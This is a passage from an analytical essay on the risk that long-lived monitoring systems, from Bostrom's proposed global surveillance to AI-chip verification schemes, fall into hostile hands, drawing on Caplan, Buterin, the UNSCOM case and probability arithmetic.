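Each captured system covered only one country or one group of people, so there were always places beyond its reach. The Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, British aircraft bombed the Dutch identity-card file, and a rebel army formed in Uganda ended the Rwandan genocide. But some researchers think humanity may eventually need worldwide *monitoring infrastructure*, a standing system of sensors, records and inspection powers that detects dangerous activity. Such a system might have to run for centuries, and its builders could not choose who would later control it, just as Methorst could not when he designed the Dutch personal card.

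### Bostrom's argument for global monitoring

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument for a global monitoring system. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A bomb actually needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

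Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15 percent of the world's population or cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade.

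Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this destructive minority, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of about 8 billion. If each of them could destroy a city, the threat of punishment would not be enough, because some would not care. Restricting materials would not work if the ingredients were as common as glass. States would have to notice the preparations and stop them, and a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom therefore concludes that a general defence would need both extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

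"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far preventive policing might go. Everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. If the system cost $140 per person each year, it would take less than 1 percent of world GDP, by the paper's calculation.

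Bostrom does not say that anyone should build a global surveillance system. He regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he leaves others to weigh the arguments overall. But he argues against waiting for proof of a threat, because a surveillance system would take years to build and instructions for a new weapon could spread within days. One answer would be to build the system early and leave most of its powers unused. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which carries a risk even if nobody intends to use those powers.

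### The objection from capture

The history of captured registers suggests an objection to this proposal:

1. A general defence against easy mass destruction must watch almost everyone and last as long as the danger does.
2. Over that time, control of the system will probably pass to people its builders did not choose.
3. The builders cannot bind those people, because whoever controls the system can change its rules, staff and software.
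4. A system that can find anyone preparing an attack can also find political opponents or members of a persecuted group.
5. If the system is global, nobody outside it can shelter its victims or force its holders to give it up.

Building a global monitoring system therefore creates a risk of worldwide persecution. The builders cannot remove that risk, and if the persecution happens, its victims may be unable to end it.

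There is good evidence that long-lived records pass from one regime to another. The Dutch registers had been under uniform rules for ninety years when the Germans took them over, and the Munich Roma registry passed through four political systems in less than seventy years. But these cases cannot show how often regimes take over such records.

Builders of a monitoring system generally cannot bind its later holders, though some safeguards do restrain a hostile successor for a time. Several of the best, such as encryption keys or a linking file kept abroad, work because the successor cannot reach them there. A global system would leave no outside country in which to keep them. Its builders could still delete data quickly or never collect it, but it is hard to see how a system could watch everyone for signs of an attack while recording very little.

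Bostrom wants the High-tech Panopticon to suppress only acts that a very large majority of people strongly oppose. That would limit how people use the system, not what the equipment can do. German officials needed months to add descent to the Dutch cards before they could use them to deport Jews. Whoever took over the High-tech Panopticon might only have to change what the software looks for.

No past case tests the claim about a world where everyone is under the regime's control, because in every case some people were beyond it. Those people made a large difference in several cases, and a capture would probably last longer without them.

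### Caplan on how long a capture could last

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which killed over 100 million civilians, did not last. Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China moderated after Stalin and Mao died, although both leaders had been secure in power while millions of their people starved. Caplan concludes that the policies ended because new leaders were unwilling to continue them, and that these leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

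A totalitarian state that cuts itself off from freer countries falls behind them and may eventually lose to them. The leaders of a totalitarian world government would have no better society to compare with their own and no rival to fear, so they could let the economy and science stagnate. Caplan therefore considers world government the most dangerous political development. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by a world government's policies could not escape them by moving abroad.

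Caplan thinks better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but would probably not prolong a regime, because the real threat comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He expects technologies such as brain scans that detect disloyalty or treatments that extend a dictator's life to do more to keep a regime in power.

This part of Caplan's argument looks weaker now than in 2008. Sceptics in a ruling party usually have to find one another before they can change its policy, and a tag that records and interprets every conversation could expose them when they try. Caplan also acknowledges that there are very few cases to learn from, and writes that the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counts as a single data point.

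In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan repeated his estimate of a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.005 percent a year. He calls the estimate a guess. Because it includes futures in which nobody builds a global monitoring system, his estimate for a world that had one would presumably be higher.

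Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied in a footnote that any world government would probably begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become later. Rwanda's identity papers illustrate the same problem, because later governments inherited them from earlier ones.

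### Buterin on privacy and decentralised defence

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, quotes the Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor is far away to describe an old limit on central power. Even a despot could not watch everyone and had to rely on local agents, who might not do what he wanted. Modern transport made distance less of an obstacle, and Buterin fears that AI could let a ruler watch everyone. A regime with enough surveillance and control might then stay in power forever.

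He asked people in online polls what they would prefer if a technology were too dangerous for everyone to have. Large majorities preferred delaying it by ten years to letting one group monopolise it, whichever group he named. The respondents were presumably mostly his own followers, so the polls are weak evidence of what the general public thinks, but they show how strongly some people distrust any one group to control such a technology.

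Buterin proposes instead to develop technologies that make defence easier without giving a central authority more power. In *d/acc* (2025), he rejects the freedom tag, arguing that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He imagines an epidemic in 2042 that ends within two months. Most buildings filter their air, and people carry pocket devices that detect the virus. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough, together with the filters, to stop the spread. The devices pool their data using cryptographic methods that reduce the risk of anyone using it for something else.

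For pandemics, Buterin's approach could avoid much of the danger of capture, because a hostile successor would gain little from an air filter. But the approach depends on a defence being possible, and Bostrom's hardest case is a weapon against which there may be none. Air filters would not protect a city from a nuclear explosion, for example. Buterin and Bostrom therefore disagree partly about which kinds of weapon will become easy to make, and nobody knows that in advance.

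Buterin accepts some central control. If he were convinced that AI required something stronger than legal liability, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One design would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, and the hardware would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The same signatures would apply to every device, so the bodies could not approve one country's machines and refuse another's.

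If each of the three bodies has an independent 10 percent chance of falling under hostile control over some period, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. Its new controller could then threaten to shut down the world's industrial AI hardware. The chance that all three do is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent, and only then could one party keep the hardware running against everyone else's wishes. The design makes a shutdown easy to abuse, but it does not give the abuser a list of people.

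### The arithmetic of capture

Suppose a monitoring system has the same chance, *h*, of hostile capture in every year. Its chance of escaping capture is 1 − *h* in one year and (1 − *h*)^T over *T* years, so the chance of at least one capture in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^T.

| Yearly chance of capture | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
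| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

A risk small enough for each generation of officials to ignore can become a likely outcome if the system lasts long enough. This matters more for a permanent defence than for, say, a refugee register that an agency plans to close in ten years.

Keeping the systems national does not reduce the average risk. Suppose 200 countries with equal populations each ran their own system, and each system had a 0.1 percent risk of capture per year. Over a century, each system would have a 9.5 percent chance of being captured, so on average this would happen in about 19 countries, with 9.5 percent of the world's people. A single global system with the same yearly risk would have a 9.5 percent chance of being captured, which would affect everyone, so the expected share of people affected is the same.

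Centralisation changes how the risk is distributed. With one global system, there is a 9.5 percent chance that everyone lives under a captured system at some point in the century, and a 90.5 percent chance that nobody does. With 200 national systems, some will almost certainly be captured, usually between 11 and 27. But if the national risks are independent, the chance that all 200 are captured during the century is about one in 10²⁰⁴.

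Someone who cares only about the average number of people affected should therefore be indifferent between the two arrangements. But by Caplan's argument, capturing every country at once is probably much worse than capturing the same number of people at different times and places, because free countries can take in refugees, show that a better life is possible and sometimes intervene.

Independence is doubtful, though. Germany took over the records of many European countries within a few years. National systems might also share a supplier, so that one flaw would expose them all, or a political movement might win power in many countries at once. If there were a 0.02 percent chance each year of an event that captured every national system, the chance of total capture over a century would be 2 percent. That is below 9.5 percent but far higher than the figure for independent systems. The expected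 number of captured countries depends only on each country's own risk, whether or not the systems are independent.

The length of a capture matters too. If a system has a chance *h* of being captured each year, and a captured system has a chance *r* of returning to acceptable hands each year, the system will spend a fraction *h*/(*h* + *r*) of its time in hostile hands in the long run. Suppose *h* is 0.1 percent. If captures last twenty years on average, *r* is 5 percent and the system is in hostile hands about 2 percent of the time. If they last a thousand years, as Caplan fears a world government might, *r* is 0.1 percent and the system is in hostile hands half the time. Succession can end a capture as well as cause one, because tyrants cannot bind their successors any more than the system's builders can.

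All these results depend on *h*, and nobody knows its value. Counting past changes of regime could give a rough figure for national registers but not for a global system, because there has never been one. The yearly risk would also rise in crises and fall in quiet decades, so the formula is better for showing how risks accumulate than for forecasting.

### Weighing capture against catastrophe

A monitoring system may be worth its risk of capture if it prevents something worse. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asks whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which international inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking because an inspectorate with that much power might extend its control beyond freezers.

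The two sides would need to agree on the values in a simple inequality. For small yearly risks, the system reduces expected harm if *e* × *p* × *D* is greater than *h* × *C*, where *p* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe without the system, *e* is the share of that risk the system removes, *D* is the harm of the catastrophe, *h* is the yearly chance that the system is captured, and *C* is the harm of capture.

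Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.2 percent and the system would halve it. If capture is as bad as the catastrophe, the system is worthwhile as long as *h* is below 0.1 percent. If capture is ten times as bad because it could last for centuries, *h* has to be below 0.01 percent. But if a black ball has already appeared and the yearly risk is 20 percent, the 0.01 percent limit rises to 1 percent.

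The objection that an occupying or successor regime could capture the system is therefore strongest while no easy and devastating weapon is known, which is also when Bostrom thinks construction may have to start. A person's view of the proposal will depend heavily on how likely they think such a weapon is to appear with little warning.

Capture could also make the system worse at detecting the dangers it was built to detect. People under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, and Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. A captured system might keep finding dissidents but miss a laboratory accident that local officials wanted to hide. Caplan adds that such regimes can be very effective against dangers they take seriously, so capture could either weaken or strengthen detection.

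A stable global order might make capture less likely. Records have reached hostile successors by six routes, and three of them (military occupation, decolonisation and transfer to another state) would mostly disappear if there were only one government. Collapse, coups and lawful succession would remain. A global system would also be much more valuable to capture than any national register, so more people would try to capture it and try harder.

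A global monitoring system might change hands even without a coup in a world capital. Germany gained control of the International Criminal Police Commission by annexing its host country. Bostrom observes that his hypothesis would be satisfied without a democratic global authority, if one superpower became dominant and imposed a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. Control of the system would then depend on that country's politics.

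Bostrom also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times could lower the risk of totalitarianism by making a hasty and more dangerous one unnecessary. His proposed system would work only if several independent parties agreed, and would show each official only what they need to see. This argument is reasonable if a crisis would produce mass surveillance anyway. It is weaker if governments in a crisis would have needed years to build such a system, because the careful project would give them one ready to use.

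### Monitoring materials instead of people

A monitoring system does not always have to identify anyone. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium without knowing the religion or politics of the people who work in the plant. If dangerous projects need scarce materials or machines, a government could monitor those and leave most people alone. Bostrom himself suggests it might be prudent to start with measures for particular technologies, such as having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA.

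By 2026 researchers had developed many ways to monitor the chips used to train and run advanced AI. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares several that would help the United States enforce its export controls. Inspectors can visit a data centre to inspect the chips, which the paper rates as invasive, or ask staff to walk through it with a camera. A newer method, which the paper rates as not invasive, measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal can travel faster, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up.

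A hostile successor that took over such a system would learn where chips are located, which would help it choose data centres to seize or attack. It would learn little about ordinary people. Some of the chip information is already public. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites open databases of chip owners and large data centres.

The proposals become more intrusive when they go beyond location. The paper on chip exports also covers methods for checking who uses the chips and for what. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that limits research as well as computing power. Inspectors would use software to review the code that runs on monitored chips without reading it themselves, and would check training data for prohibited material. Code and data are the work of identifiable researchers, and training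 data can contain other people's writing.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's machines and the outside world to produce evidence of how the operator uses them. If the data centre runs a public chatbot, people's questions pass through that link. A fingerprint reveals much less than the message itself, but depending on the design, someone who already had a copy of the message might be able to use the fingerprint to confirm that it had passed through.

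| What is monitored | People identifiable in the records | What a hostile holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Scientists and plant staff whom inspectors deal with | Spy on or sabotage facilities |
| Location of AI chips | Owners and operators | Seize or attack data centres |
| Code, training data and network traffic | Researchers, possibly users | Steal research, trace some messages |
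| DNA orders | Customers | Find biologists, learn what they ordered |
| Weekly approval for AI hardware | Nobody | Threaten to stop all of it |
| Everyone's speech and movements | Everyone | Find any opponent or group |

DNA synthesis is harder than uranium to monitor without collecting information about people. A sequence that is dangerous in a stranger's hands may be routine in a vaccine laboratory, so the seller has to know who the customer is. Bostrom's list of limited measures includes customer checks, background checks and the monitoring of scientists inside laboratories. Even these would create records about people, although far fewer than the High-tech Panopticon would.

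Monitoring objects also leaves gaps. The paper on research restrictions acknowledges that its code reviews could not prevent research in small secret data centres, and the one on fingerprinting does not cover undeclared computers. A government worried about these gaps might start watching the people who could exploit them, such as chip buyers and AI researchers.

The gaps will probably grow as hardware improves. *Vitalik's new article* (2025), a translation of an essay by Buterin, calls hardware control a stopgap, because what requires a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. Inspectors can count large data centres without entering anyone's home, but they could not count laptops that way. Monitoring materials is therefore a good alternative to monitoring people only as long as the dangerous activity needs equipment that is scarce, large or hard to hide.

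### What happened to the inspections in Iraq

An international inspection system can be misused without a change of regime. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to monitor weapons and factories. UNSCOM destroyed a great deal, but it had few intelligence resources of its own and relied on governments to lend it experts and equipment.

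In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM as cover for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites, and relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad. According to the newspaper, American technicians who helped build the relay network had hidden antennas in it that picked up Iraqi military communications, without UNSCOM's knowledge. UNSCOM also ran its own eavesdropping operation, with help from several governments, to find out how Iraq was concealing weapons.

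UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The targets included the security services that protected Saddam Hussein, and some analysts concluded that information from the inspections had helped select the targets. Iraq did not let UN inspectors return until November 2002.

UNSCOM remained under the UN's control, so this was infiltration by a powerful member, not capture by a successor. There is no sign that anyone used its records to persecute ordinary Iraqis, which supports the argument for monitoring materials. But the case also shows that equipment installed to monitor factories can collect information about people. Such misuse can damage inspections when it is discovered, as it gave Iraq a good reason to distrust the inspectors.

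The Security Council learned from this and had UNSCOM's successor employ its inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Designers of chip monitoring have a similar problem, because a device on a data centre's main link would be well placed for spying. It is therefore important that the fingerprinting proposal tries to avoid processors that both sides would have to trust.

Nuclear inspections have also identified individuals. In March 2007 a UN Security Council resolution imposed sanctions on several named Iranian scientists, including Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had asked to interview. A bomb injured Abbasi-Davani in 2010, and gunfire killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020. Iranian officials have accused the agency of helping assassins identify scientists, but have not proved it. The attackers very probably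 had their own intelligence, so the list may have made no difference. Still, inspectors eventually have to question the people who handled a material to find out what happened to it.

### What AI adds to old records

Until recently, a captor needed many clerks to use a large paper archive. If a clerk can read and copy one card a minute, ten million cards take about 20,800 eight-hour days, or a year's work for 83 clerks. Software that reads a hundred scanned cards a second could finish in 28 hours, although people would still have to scan the cards and correct the mistakes.

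Software that can read old records and link the names in them would have changed several of the historical cases. Myanmar's immigration staff had to guess at handwriting on old forms, and Ritter's institute was still tracing Roma family trees after eight years. Such software might produce a rough version of those trees from birth and marriage records in days. A paper archive can therefore become more dangerous long after people stop adding to it.

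A Dutch archive shows how digitisation can change access to old files. After the war, the Netherlands investigated several hundred thousand people suspected of collaborating with the Germans. In January 2025 a digitisation project put about 425,000 of their names online. The project had also planned to publish scanned files with searchable text, but postponed this after the data protection authority objected. When the files were only on paper, a reader usually had to request a particular person's file. A full-text search could also find witnesses, relatives and victims who never had files of their own.

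The use of photographs has changed even more. The German security police could compare a suspect's identity card with the duplicate in The Hague, but they could not search millions of duplicates for an unknown face. Face-matching software can do this, so a photograph taken for a card or payroll can now identify a person much as a fingerprint does. In 2022 Ukrainian officials used such software to identify dead Russian soldiers from pictures the soldiers had presumably posted on social media for other reasons.

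Such searches produce false matches. If the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search of six million photographs will produce about six. Police can narrow these down by age and address, but a regime willing to arrest innocent people may not do so. Faces also change with age, so an old photograph is less useful than an old fingerprint. Campaigners sometimes credit governments with face-matching technology they do not have, as happened with Myanmar's checkpoints.

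AI could also weaken the safeguard of leaving out a sensitive field, because software can guess religion or ethnicity from names, birthplaces and relatives. In the imaginary country of five million people with a minority of 40,000, a program that classifies 95 percent of each group correctly would find 38,000 members of the minority, but it would also flag 248,000 other people. Only 13 percent of the people flagged would belong to the minority, so the regime would have to check further or persecute far more people than it intended. Leaving out the field therefore still gives some protection, but less as the guesses improve and the regime links more records.

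*Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that governments' ability to collect and use information once improved slowly enough for institutions to adjust, but that digital improvements now come so quickly that corrections are late and incomplete. The problem is worse for a captured archive, because its former owners cannot correct anything. They would have had to foresee what software might do with the data decades after they collected it.

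Automation may also make a regime that seizes a monitoring system less dependent on staff. The Taliban tried to make technicians return to work, and the Germans relied on thousands of Dutch officials, a few of whom secretly altered records. Buterin points out in *My techno-optimism* that people who had to carry out orders saved lives during the Holocaust, and fears that robot armies would remove this check. Software that reads, links and searches records could remove it from offices too. The regime would still need passwords, working machines and people to make arrests, but it might no longer need clerks, who could alter or lose files.
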